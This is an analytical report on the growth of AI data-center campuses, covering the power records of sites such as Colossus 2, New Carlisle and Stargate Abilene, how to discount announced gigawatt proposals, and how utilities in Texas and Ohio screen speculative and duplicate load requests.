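Epoch estimated growth of 2.3 times a year by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the first six values. The 90% confidence interval is 1.9 to 2.7 times a year, which means a doubling every 8 to 13 months.

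The later records were 19% and 11% below this line, which gives about 1,270 MW for the largest campus in mid-October and 1,400 MW at the end of November. Refitting the line to all eight points gives growth of about 2.1 times a year, or a doubling every 11 months. That is within the original interval, so it does not show that growth has slowed.

There are only six points, and half of them come from one campus, New Carlisle. The estimates count each of its first 16 buildings as about 57 MW, so if that value is wrong, all three of its early records are wrong in the same direction. The effect on the trend would be modest. If the three values were 20% too high, the true growth rate would be about 2.1 instead of 2.3.

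Errors in the dates matter too, since six months is a quarter of a two-year chart. Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and power values within their likely errors 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting growth rates were 1.5 and 2.9 times a year. Epoch still prefers its original estimate because random errors in dates tend to flatten a fitted line, but the range is too wide to rely on the estimate's second digit.

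A larger campus could also be missing from the list. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Much of the missing capacity is probably in smaller data centers, because a gigawatt campus is hard to hide and Epoch searched for the biggest sites first.

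The record for computing capacity has grown faster than the record for power. In an analysis starting with Colossus 1 in August 2024, Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Dividing that by the yearly growth factor for power, 2.3, gives about 1.4, which matches the 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency that Epoch uses. The match is only weak evidence for that gain, because Epoch calculates most campuses' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips they likely use.

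### How fast each campus grew

The pace of construction varied a great deal from one campus to another.

| Campus | Construction began | First operation | Latest size | MW added per month after first operation | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 35 MW, August 2024 | 340 MW, July 2025 | 27 | Mobile gas generators, then mostly grid |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 398 MW, June 2025 | 1,037 MW, October 2026 | 40 | Grid |
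| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW, September 2025 | 824 MW, November 2026 | 55 | Grid and on-site gas |
| Meta Prometheus | April 2022 | 76 MW, October 2025 | 676 MW, November 2026 | 44 | Dedicated gas plants for the tents |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 321 MW, October 2025 | 636 MW, June 2026 | 39 | Grid |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 369 MW, April 2026 | 369 MW | – | Grid |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 | 1,246 MW, November 2026 | 75 | Gas turbines |

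*IT power, from Epoch AI's estimates.*

The monthly rates exclude each campus's first block of capacity, so they favor campuses that opened small. Measured from the start of construction, Colossus 2 added 59 MW a month, New Carlisle and Abilene about 30 each, and Fairwater Wisconsin 11.

Campuses also add capacity in bursts. New Carlisle added 57 MW a month between June 2025 and March 2026, as Amazon finished nine buildings that had been under construction for some time. Over the next seven months it added only 18 MW a month. In June 2026, the land for the 14 buildings due in March 2028 had only early foundation work. Extrapolating from one fast or slow half-year would therefore be misleading.

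Colossus 1 began in a former Electrolux factory, which saved the time of constructing a new building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, and the first 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2, just over four months later. Expansion to 340 MW took until July 2025. Capacity then temporarily fell to 268 MW while the owner replaced the cooling equipment and waited for a third substation. In May 2026 Anthropic, which had agreed to rent the whole site, gave its capacity as more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips, which agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate.

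At Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists two as operating at the end of 2025, four in May 2026 and six in September. Oracle's statements are consistent with this timeline. It reported 200 MW in operation in April, and told investors in September that it had delivered 618 MW, or six buildings. The date for the last two, November, is an estimate based on their appearance in March. OpenAI has pulled out of a planned expansion at the site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

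An existing 200 MW substation helped Abilene start early because it could supply the first two buildings while construction continued on a 1 GW substation and a gas plant. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says the developer, Crusoe, finished those two buildings in 12 months. The 12 months run from the start of vertical construction in September 2024 to the company's announcement a year later. The second building took almost 19 months from land clearing to Epoch's date for full operation.

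A campus described as "operational" may have only some of its planned buildings running. Microsoft's chief executive announced in April 2026 that the Fairwater site in Wisconsin was going live ahead of schedule, and the company's president later called it "fully operational", according to Baxtel, a data-center directory. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one of the 11 planned buildings as running in July 2026. The Atlanta site grew in two steps of almost equal size because Microsoft brings Fairwater buildings into use in pairs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no further growth there, although two more buildings were under construction in May 2026 for a tenant that Epoch had not identified.

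Prometheus is the clearest case of finished buildings without power. Meta puts up large weatherproof tents there to save construction time. Epoch AI found five of them structurally complete in May 2026, but the power plant next door was still under construction, and the first four tents did not start operating until August. Twelve more tents farther north looked finished by the end of August. Six of those needed power from a gas plant that would open in November, and the other six may not have power until the third quarter of 2028.

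Epoch has also lowered its own figures for Prometheus. Its earlier analysis of the power record put the campus at 493 MW in May 2026, but its current timeline shows 368 MW for that month. Estimates based on finished buildings and cooling equipment can easily be too high when the power supply is missing.

### Gas turbines at Colossus

Utilities had told Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, that a grid connection for its first cluster would take years, so it rented power plants on trailers. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-center projects, dates the arrival of mobile gas generators at Colossus 1 to June 2024 and the start of the first cluster to September. By May 2025 the site had 150 MW of grid power, and satellite images suggest that a further substation has since raised this to 300 MW. The company then removed many of the temporary turbines, though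 12 remained in May 2026, with about 198 MW of capacity.

Colossus 2 had no utility power as of May 2026. Its electricity came from turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, over lines that cross the state border. Cleanview lists 18 mobile turbines there in the summer of 2025, 27 totaling 495 MW at the end of the year, and about 59 totaling 1.3 GW in mid-May 2026. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* had reported that Solaris, xAI's main turbine rental company, expected to have 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Some of the turbines in Cleanview's count may come from other suppliers, but xAI built its supply faster than that schedule suggested.

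The turbine count is also a check on the size of the campus. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1.3 GW of generation could support about 930 MW of IT power, close to Epoch's estimate of 946 MW for June. That would leave almost no spare capacity for maintenance or breakdowns, so either the campus rarely runs at its full rating or its peak PUE is below 1.4. Epoch's November estimate of 1,246 MW would require about 1.7 GW at the same PUE, more than the turbines counted in May could supply.

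Opponents of the project argue that xAI ran the turbines without the permits it needed. The dispute is partly about whether the trailer-mounted units are mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator considers them mobile and exempts them from permitting for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that they count as stationary under federal law because they cannot move under their own power. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI was running the turbines in violation of federal law.

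In March 2026 the Mississippi regulator approved 41 permanent generators with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. In April the law center appealed the approval and joined the NAACP and the environmental group Earthjustice in a lawsuit over the temporary units. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 temporary units, but the regulator then confirmed 46. In mid-May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down. Cleanview reported the company's reply that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

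SpaceX told investors that an injunction or a revoked permit could harm its AI business. The campus, the largest in the world, faced litigation over most or all of its power supply during much of its expansion. Epoch's November estimate shows that the campus grew by 300 MW after June, which suggests that the turbines kept running. The one-year exemption for the units that arrived in summer 2025 would have expired by November, so continued operation depended on new permits, replacements or the regulator choosing not to enforce the permit requirement.

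Turbines explain only part of the speed at Colossus 2. xAI also started with an existing building, while Amazon and Crusoe started on bare ground. On-site gas does not guarantee a quick start, as the tents at Prometheus show. Renting mobile turbines helped xAI because it could install them before it had permanent plants. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* contrasts this approach with New Carlisle and Fairwater, which depend on the utility grid. New Carlisle still held the power record for most of the period from June 2025 to November 2026.

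### From groundbreaking to 1 GW

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it expected five campuses to reach 1 GW between January and July 2026. That forecast was for facility power, so it shouldn't be tested against the IT figures above, in which no campus reached 1 GW until October. The next table converts those figures to facility power, using a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for the rest.

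| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power at the end of that month | Reached 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 MW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 330 MW | by June 15, 2026 | up to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 450 MW | not by November 30 (890 MW) | at least 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 520 MW | not by November 30 (950 MW) | at least 6 months |
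| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 580 MW | November 2026 | about 4 months |

All five campuses were forecast to pass 1 GW by the end of July, but only two had done so by then. A third followed in November. The median delay is about four months and won't change however long the remaining two take. On average, the campuses had a little over half of the expected power at the end of their forecast months.

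A four-month delay is large for forecasts that looked only two to eight months ahead. Measured from the day of the forecast, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 took about twice as long as expected, and Abilene took 1.4 times as long. The Colossus 2 figure is an upper limit, because the campus crossed 1 GW between the April and June estimates.

The campuses that fell short of 1 GW did so for different reasons. Prometheus is late, mainly because of its power plants. It should pass 1 GW in January 2027, when another building opens, if its PUE is 1.4, or in July if its PUE is 1.2. At Fairwater Atlanta, the error was in the estimated size. All four of Microsoft's known buildings there are running, but together they need less than 1 GW. An IT power estimate 12% higher would have put the site above 1 GW, so the shortfall is well within the measurement's uncertainty.

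Other predictions from the same announcement were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and by the end of November it had almost 1.5 million. Epoch expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin to open in March, and it opened in April. Overall, Epoch predicted the size of these sites more accurately than their timing.

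Among the completed ramp-ups, Colossus 2 took at most 1.3 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power, New Carlisle took 2.1 years and Abilene took 2.4. The range expected in 2025 was 1 to 3.6 years, and the low end was xAI's own 12-month target for Colossus 2. Prometheus will take about five years counting from the first land clearing in 2022, but Meta did not clear the northern part of the site until June 2025, so that figure is weak evidence of how fast a company can build an AI campus today.

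A campus that breaks ground in early 2028 could therefore reach 1 GW before the end of 2030, if it has a power source. Even short delays matter for larger sites. At a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, delaying each new record by four months reduces the capacity of the largest campus on any given date by about a quarter.

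## Judging an announced gigawatt campus

The largest proposals of late 2026 are several times the size of any campus now running. SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW for a site in Arizona, and a developer in Utah has announced 9 GW. Such figures normally describe the finished campus, with every permit granted and every building full. Estimating how much of a proposal could be running by a given date takes five steps:

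1. Convert the announced figure to IT power.
2. Separate the first phase from the full build, and find a date for each.
3. Check whether the project has land, zoning approval, air permits, a signed power contract, a substation that already carries power, and a named tenant.
4. Estimate the IT power that could be running by the target date if the project goes ahead, based on the build times of earlier campuses.
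5. Multiply by the probability that it goes ahead.

### What the number covers

The Western Downs Digital Park, a campus planned for Anthropic in Queensland, Australia, has three published power figures. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) cites Reuters for a planned computing load of 1.44 GW. *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (MacroBusiness, 2026) gives a peak of 2.16 GW across four data halls of 360 MW each. *State tells council to pause development decision on Western Downs Digital Park* (Howland, 2026) gives a maximum demand of 3.24 GW.

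Four halls of 360 MW make 1.44 GW, so that figure is probably IT power, and 2.16 GW would then be facility power at a PUE of 1.5. The third figure, 3.24 GW, is exactly 1.5 times the second, so someone may have added the allowance for cooling twice, or it may include two more buildings of the same size. The figure to compare with New Carlisle or Colossus 2 is 1.44 GW.

Epoch AI found that companies had reported IT power for some sites in Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and facility power for others. The developer Vantage gives 1.4 GW of IT power for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch converts that to about 2 GW of facility power because summers there are hot and the cooling system saves water but uses more electricity.

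The 6 GW requested in Arizona is probably facility power, which at a PUE of 1.4 would leave 4.3 GW for IT equipment.

Delivery dates can matter more than the conversion. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, published in July 2026, describes 3.2 GW that Georgia Power would deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032. Evenly spaced deliveries would give the campus 1.9 GW by the end of 2030 if they began early in 2028, or 1.6 GW if they began late that year. The first phase of the Utah campus is 1.5 GW, a sixth of the announced total.

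Announced budgets are a poor guide to a campus's size. Epoch AI's cost estimates for three Stargate sites in Texas come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips. At that price, the $50 billion announced for the Arizona campus would equip only 1.3 GW, and OpenAI's $20 billion in Georgia would equip about 0.5 GW. The companies probably left most of the chips out of these budgets or counted only the early phases.

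Land is a more useful check. The Arizona application covers about 747 acres, which works out to 8 MW per acre at full size. Vantage's campus in Shackelford County has 1,200 acres for 2 GW, or less than 2 MW per acre. SpaceX would have to build much more densely than Vantage or acquire more land, especially if it also puts power plants on the site.

### What a missing item has meant in practice

A company usually needs local zoning approval before it can start building, and officials can change the terms or the timetable until they grant it. The Queensland campus already had federal environmental approval and a lease with Anthropic when the state suspended the local council's decision.

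**Air permits** have been a weaker barrier. Colossus 2 became the largest campus in the world while its turbine permits were in dispute. A company that relies on turbines without settled permits may build quickly, but a court could shut the site down.

If a developer has a **power contract**, the delivery schedule determines how soon the campus gets its electricity. A developer without a contract can generate its own, as SpaceX did. OpenAI wrote that it was "contracting" with Georgia Power, which could mean it had signed an agreement or was still negotiating.

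A campus needs a working substation, because a signed power contract does not help until the equipment can carry the power, as Meta found with its tents in Ohio. Abilene's existing substation could supply only two buildings. Epoch AI's timeline shows a larger one close to completion in January 2026, about four months before the next two buildings started.

**A tenant.** OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW. The area's planned power is still 2.1 GW, but two competitors now split what one AI developer could have used. If Crusoe, the site's developer, operates both parts, they might still count as one campus under a loose reading of Epoch's definition, but OpenAI could not expect to use all 2.1 GW for a training run.

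### Stargate: 9 GW planned, about 1.2 GW running

Among large programs, Stargate has the best documentation for checking announcements against progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted seven US sites with a combined planned facility power of more than 9 GW, due by 2029. Only the Abilene site was running. Epoch first estimated its power at 0.6 GW, then halved the estimate to 0.3 GW after Oracle disclosed that 200 MW of IT power was in operation.

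| Site | Planned facility power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | All eight buildings running in November 2026, by Epoch's estimate |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Nothing running in July; first building due in late 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundation work in April |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Nothing running in July; first building due in October |
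| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared in April |

About 3% of the planned power was running in April. In November the share was about 13%, plus anything that has opened at the other sites since July, which is probably little. The date given for the first building in Shackelford County is when Vantage will hand it over to the tenant, who will still have to install the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1,400 MW of IT power there but listed none online in July.

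The program's total is also a poor guide to the size of its largest site. That site, in New Mexico, would have 2.2 GW of facility power, or about 1.6 GW of IT power. Cleanview lists it at 2.45 GW, powered by fuel cells with no grid connection. It found no above-ground construction there as of April.

Some of the program's early dates were far too optimistic. Evertiq's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) reported in September 2025 that the Lordstown site was already under construction and would be operational in 2026. It also reported that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027. Seven months after the report, satellite images showed no large data-center construction at Lordstown and one partly framed building in Milam County. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* now projects that the Texas site will be complete at the end of 2028,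 39 months after the September 2025 report rather than 18.

OpenAI measures progress differently. On April 29, 2026, it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. A week earlier, Oracle had reported 200 MW in operation at Abilene. "Secured" evidently refers to agreements and sites, so OpenAI's figure counts as contracted capacity at best.

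### How analysts discount a pipeline

Uptime Institute applies a single discount to all proposed data centers above 100 MW, estimating that 25% of their planned power will be in active use. For Stargate, that would be about 2.3 GW, and Abilene alone already supplies half of that. With buildings going up at several other sites, 25% looks too low for Stargate, though it may be too high for a proposal that still lacks zoning approval.

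EPRI's 2026 scenarios avoid this problem by counting different shares of the projects under construction, in advanced planning and in early planning. For judging a single campus, its stage of development is more informative than an industry-wide average.

Analysts can also assume a later completion date instead of less power. In the campuses Epoch AI has followed, the median time from land clearing to 1 GW was 2 to 2.5 years. Workers began clearing the Milam County site in September 2025, which suggests completion around the start of 2028. Epoch added another year because delays are more likely than speedups and there are few past examples.

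There is little evidence on whether campuses meet their announced dates. The median delay of about four months in Epoch's 1 GW forecasts applies to campuses already well into construction. The Milam County site, where land clearing had barely begun, is almost two years behind its announced schedule. Adding a few months to the announced date is therefore reasonable for a campus with roofs and cooling equipment in place, but far too little for one that exists only as an application.

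### Local opposition

According to Howland, 625 of the 627 submissions the Western Downs council received on the Queensland campus objected or asked for a delay. A petition against the campus gathered almost 25,000 signatures between August and the end of November, according to The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026). Queensland is preparing rules that would move approval from councils to the state and require developers to show community support. Under those rules, opposition on this scale could be formal grounds for blocking a project.

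Eight disputed projects give a rough idea of the consequences:

| Project | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Goodman, Sydney | Scrapped |
| NextDC, Melbourne | Delayed |
| Western Downs, Queensland | Decision paused |
| Stratos, Utah | Reduced in size |
| SpaceX, Brownsville, Texas | County refused a tax break |
| Colossus 3, Arizona | Awaiting a county vote |
| Stargate, Saline Township | Under construction |
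| Stargate, Lordstown | Future data centers banned locally |

Only one of the eight projects has been cancelled outright, and at A$1.2 billion it was far smaller than the gigawatt campuses. The eight are not a random sample, because news outlets cover disputes and may miss a developer who quietly drops a site. Constantin reports that developers shelved or paused several other Australian projects in 2026.

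Opponents can also make a project more expensive without stopping it. SpaceX plans to spend $24 billion on its Brownsville campus, which would generate its own electricity. The Cameron County commission voted against a tax break in November, so the company is seeking one from the city of Starbase, where two of the three commissioners work for SpaceX (Giella, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*).

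A lack of early opposition is weak evidence that a community will accept a campus, because residents may not know about it yet. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI in Georgia* that non-disclosure agreements covered the negotiations over OpenAI's project in the state and that the announcement surprised residents.

### Four proposals in December 2026

**Colossus 3, Arizona.** The Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission is due to vote on a permit on December 9. County staff have recommended approval despite heavy public opposition, according to *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026). Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had asked the commission to delay the vote. If the commission votes yes, county supervisors could appeal, state agencies must review the plan, and the Arizona Corporation Commission must approve power agreements with two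 electric cooperatives, according to local reporting summarized in *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026). SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion in grid upgrades.

The public radio station KJZZ reported that the campus would run on gas turbines until the local cooperative could generate 6 GW. The turbines that supplied Colossus 2 in May 2026 averaged 22 MW each, so 6 GW would take about 270 of them.

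If SpaceX breaks ground in early 2027, the campus would have about 1.4 GW of IT power at the end of 2030, assuming it takes the typical 2.5 years to reach 1 GW of facility power and then grows at New Carlisle's rate of 40 MW a month. If SpaceX repeated its speed at Colossus 2, which took 1.3 years to reach 1 GW and grew by 75 MW a month, the campus would have about 3 GW, still well below the 4.3 GW that the full request would support.

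In June 2026, the investor Kevin O'Leary agreed to shrink the Stratos data center project in Utah after the president of the state senate demanded a large reduction. The planned power fell by only 17%, according to *New 'Wonder Valley' data center diagrams reveal 17% power reduction* (Roth, 2026). If the original plan was for 9 GW, about 7.5 GW remains. The halving described in *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half* (Thurgood, 2026) and other reports refers to the project's land.

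The project has faced three lawsuits, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. The developer has since applied for a water permit, and KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* described the application as the most detailed look yet at the plan. O'Leary's company does not train AI models, so the campus would also need a tenant. Only the 1.5 GW first phase could realistically be ready by 2030.

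**OpenAI's proposed Georgia data center** has a named user, a utility (Georgia Power) and a delivery schedule. WSB-TV's *New data center may use more electricity than anything else in Georgia* (2026) described it as approved in August. Its 2030 capacity depends mainly on how much of the 3.2 GW the utility delivers in the first three years and how soon OpenAI can install chips after each delivery.

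**Western Downs, Queensland.** Queensland's deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, ordered the pause on November 27. It lasts 60 business days, so it will end in late February 2027 at the earliest. The state is considering taking over the decision. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of Shell has asked the council to hold the project until the company's gas operations are protected. The developer, Zerra DC, has not ruled out building its own gas plant, which suggests that the power supply is also unsettled. The four buildings were planned to open in stages from 2027. If the project is approved in mid-2027 and takes a typical time to build, two or three could be running at the end of 2030.

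The next table applies the last two steps of the procedure. The probabilities are rough judgments based on each project's approvals and contracts.

| Proposal | Full build, IT power | IT power at the end of 2030 if it goes ahead | Probability | Expected IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 3 | 4.3 GW | 2.0 GW | 60% | 1.2 GW |
| Stratos | 5.4 GW | 1.1 GW | 25% | 0.3 GW |
| OpenAI, Georgia | 2.3 GW | 1.3 GW | 70% | 0.9 GW |
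| Western Downs | 1.4 GW | 0.9 GW | 50% | 0.5 GW |

*Full build for Stratos is after the 17% cut. The first three rows assume a PUE of 1.4.*

Together, the four campuses have an expected capacity of almost 3 GW at the end of 2030, about a fifth of their full size. The main reason is that most of their later phases would still be unfinished. Even if all four went ahead, they would have only about 5 GW running by then.

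Expected capacity is useful for adding up many projects, but it understates the likely size of the largest one, since only one project has to succeed to set the record. The middle column is more useful for estimating that size. Colossus 3 at 2 GW would be only slightly larger than New Carlisle is due to be in March 2028. At 3 GW it would be much larger, but it would need about 4.2 GW at the meter, more than three times the capacity of the turbines that supplied Colossus 2 in May 2026.

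## Discounting speculative and duplicate requests in utility forecasts

Utilities and grid operators plan for future demand largely by adding up load requests, which are customers' applications for a stated amount of power. The total can overstate demand even more than a list of announced campuses does, because it can count the same campus several times.

### How one campus becomes several requests

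A developer rarely knows in advance which utility can deliver a gigawatt first, so it applies to several and keeps the best offer. The AI company that needs the campus may also negotiate with competing developers, each with its own candidate sites. Landowners without a tenant apply too, because land with a promise of power sells for more. Each utility sees only the applications it receives and may count each one in full in its forecast.

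Suppose an AI company wants one campus of 1,000 MW:

| Applicant | Requests | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1,000 MW at each of three sites | 3,000 MW |
| Developer B | 1,500 MW at each of two sites, to leave room for growth | 3,000 MW |
| Landowner without a tenant | 1,000 MW at one site | 1,000 MW |

The six requests add up to 7,000 MW for a campus that needs 1,000 MW. Even if every utility gave its requests only a 50% chance, their combined forecast would be 3,500 MW. That is too high because it treats the requests as independent, although choosing one site cancels the other five. If all six sites were equally likely to be chosen, each request should count for about 170 MW, but a utility can't work that out from its own applications.

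Duplicate requests inflate the total requested power but don't change the size of the campus that gets built. In this example, a forecaster should divide the total by seven, but should not divide Developer A's 1,000 MW request by seven to estimate the size of the campus.

### The Texas queue

The queue of large-load requests at ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025 (Latitude Media, *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*). It passed 410 GW by early April 2026, after the utility Oncor submitted a large group of requests (RTO Insider, *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW*, 2026). In June, the total was about 474 GW, about 90% of it from data centers, according to ERCOT's chief executive (Vegas, *ERCOT Update*, 2026).

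Very little of this was running. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown for April 2026:

| Stage | Power | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Energized | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

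The 2% in the last two rows is not a completion rate, because most of the requests were less than 18 months old and even serious projects had had little time to build. The energized figure also isn't directly comparable with the others, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines it by the highest consumption observed so far, while the other rows show what customers asked for.

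ERCOT's forecasts already included the requests. Its preliminary April forecast put peak demand at 367,790 MW in 2032, over four times the record of 85,508 MW set in August 2023. Large loads accounted for more than 250,000 MW of the forecast peak, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

In the mid-Atlantic, PJM's forecasts also depend on what its member utilities report. In January 2025 PJM forecast that its summer peak would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, sorts its data-center customers into three contract stages. A customer first authorizes the engineering of a substation, then authorizes its construction, and finally signs an electric service agreement, owing more at each stage if it withdraws. In December 2024 Dominion had about 40 GW of data-center demand across the three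 stages, more than the data-center growth PJM expected across its whole region by 2030. Much of that demand would arrive after 2030, if at all, so only the signed service agreements are comparable to a contracted campus.

### What happened when AEP Ohio asked for money

The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data-center agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 and applied for special rules in May 2024, according to Power Magazine. By then, 50 customers had requested a total of 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The state's utility commission approved a new tariff (a set of prices and contract terms) in July 2025.

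The tariff requires new data centers above 25 MW to sign a 12-year contract, with up to four years to reach full load, and to pay three years' worth of charges if they leave early. Customers without a strong enough credit rating must also post collateral equal to half their minimum charges. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a data center pays for at least 85% of the energy it says it needs each month, even if it uses less.

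New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that the requests then shrank in two steps. Developers had 45 days to submit a formal study request and pay a one-time fee, and they did so for 13,023 MW at 36 sites, 57% less than the original 30 GW. AEP Ohio then studied the sites and offered contracts. By February 2026, developers had signed for 5,642 MW, a further 57% reduction that left the total 81% below the original 30 GW.

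More than half of the original 30 GW therefore disappeared before anyone had to sign a long contract. Some of it was probably duplicate or speculative, but the figures do not show how much. Developers may also have taken real projects to other utilities or decided to generate their own power, as Meta did for part of its Prometheus campus in central Ohio. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, argues that AEP never had good evidence for the 30 GW, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If the association is right, part of the drop was a correction to a bad estimate.

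Besides the 5,642 MW, AEP Ohio has contracts for 12,219 MW that it signed before the tariff took effect, for a total of 17,861 MW. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* says that the earlier customers are exempt from the new terms for now, so more than two-thirds of the contracted load has not had to meet the stricter requirements. The company expects about 18,000 MW of projects to come online by 2035, according to WOWO, while its existing customers' combined peak has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years.

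### What each requirement screens out

Deposits, contracts, land documents and disclosures remove different kinds of requests.

| Requirement | Requests it removes | Requests that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or financial security | Applicants with little money behind them | Rich companies holding several sites |
| Minimum-payment contract | Duplicates, and requests for more power than the customer expects to use | Projects whose owners misjudge demand or construction time |
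| Proof of site control | Applicants with no land | Landowners with no tenant |
| Contract with the eventual user | Landowners with no tenant | A tenant's own duplicate sites |
| Disclosure of similar requests | Duplicates that the applicant admits to | Requests by competing developers for the same tenant |

A deposit that is large for a speculator can be negligible for an AI company. ERCOT's security requirement of $50,000 per megawatt comes to $50 million for a 1 GW campus. Epoch AI estimated a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for three Texas sites. At that rate, a 1 GW campus with a PUE of 1.4 would cost about $27 billion. Deposits on five such sites would total $250 million, less than 1% of the cost of one campus, and an earlier connection could easily be worth more.

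Minimum payments are harder to get around. Under the Ohio terms, a customer that signs for 1,000 MW and uses 600 MW pays for 850 MW. A customer that signed for the same campus in two places would have to pay for both. The disadvantage for planners is that customers sign these contracts only after the utility has studied the request.

Site control is a weaker test than it sounds, because ERCOT accepts an option to buy or lease the land later, as well as a deed or a lease. Options can be cheap enough for a developer to hold them on several sites.

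Disclosure is the only requirement aimed directly at duplicates, and it relies mostly on applicants' honesty. In slides for the state's utility commission, ERCOT (2026) listed documents it might request to verify the other requirements, such as purchase orders for equipment or contracts with builders, but it listed no further evidence for the disclosures. ERCOT can compare an applicant's answers with the rest of its own queue, but it doesn't receive the applications the same company submits in Ohio or Virginia. In the earlier example, Developer A could truthfully disclose its three sites without knowing about Developer B's two.

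### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set connection standards for sites with a demand of 75 MW or more. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes the aim as supporting business and keeping the grid reliable while avoiding "stranded" costs, which everyone else has to pay when a utility builds equipment for a customer who never comes. The law also makes large customers contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 6*).

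The commission divided the implementation of SB 6 into five projects, according to Mondaq's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*. The main one covers study fees, proof of site control, disclosures and backup generation. The law sets the minimum study fee at $100,000, which is trivial for a gigawatt campus. The commission published a draft of the connection rule in March 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* called the draft's financial obligations and disclosure requirements substantial.

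The law also requires utilities to be able to disconnect large loads that joined the grid after 2025 if ERCOT orders emergency outages. It restricts data centers that want to connect directly to an existing power plant, because the rest of the grid may depend on that plant. The Public Utility Commission of Texas implemented this restriction in *16 TAC §25.205*. According to Vegas, it covers only plants that existed before September 1, 2025, so a developer who builds a new plant for a campus avoids it.

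ERCOT applied the new approach to its queue through Batch Zero, a one-time study that assesses many large loads together instead of one by one. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) said it planned to use the commission's draft standards to decide which projects could enter. The final entry rules took effect in July, and ERCOT's preliminary count covered 688 requests totaling 498 GW. It excluded 315 requests, totaling 274 GW, because they had no qualifying earlier study. Another 47, totaling 20 GW, had not supplied a dynamic model, a computer model of how the site would respond to grid disturbances.

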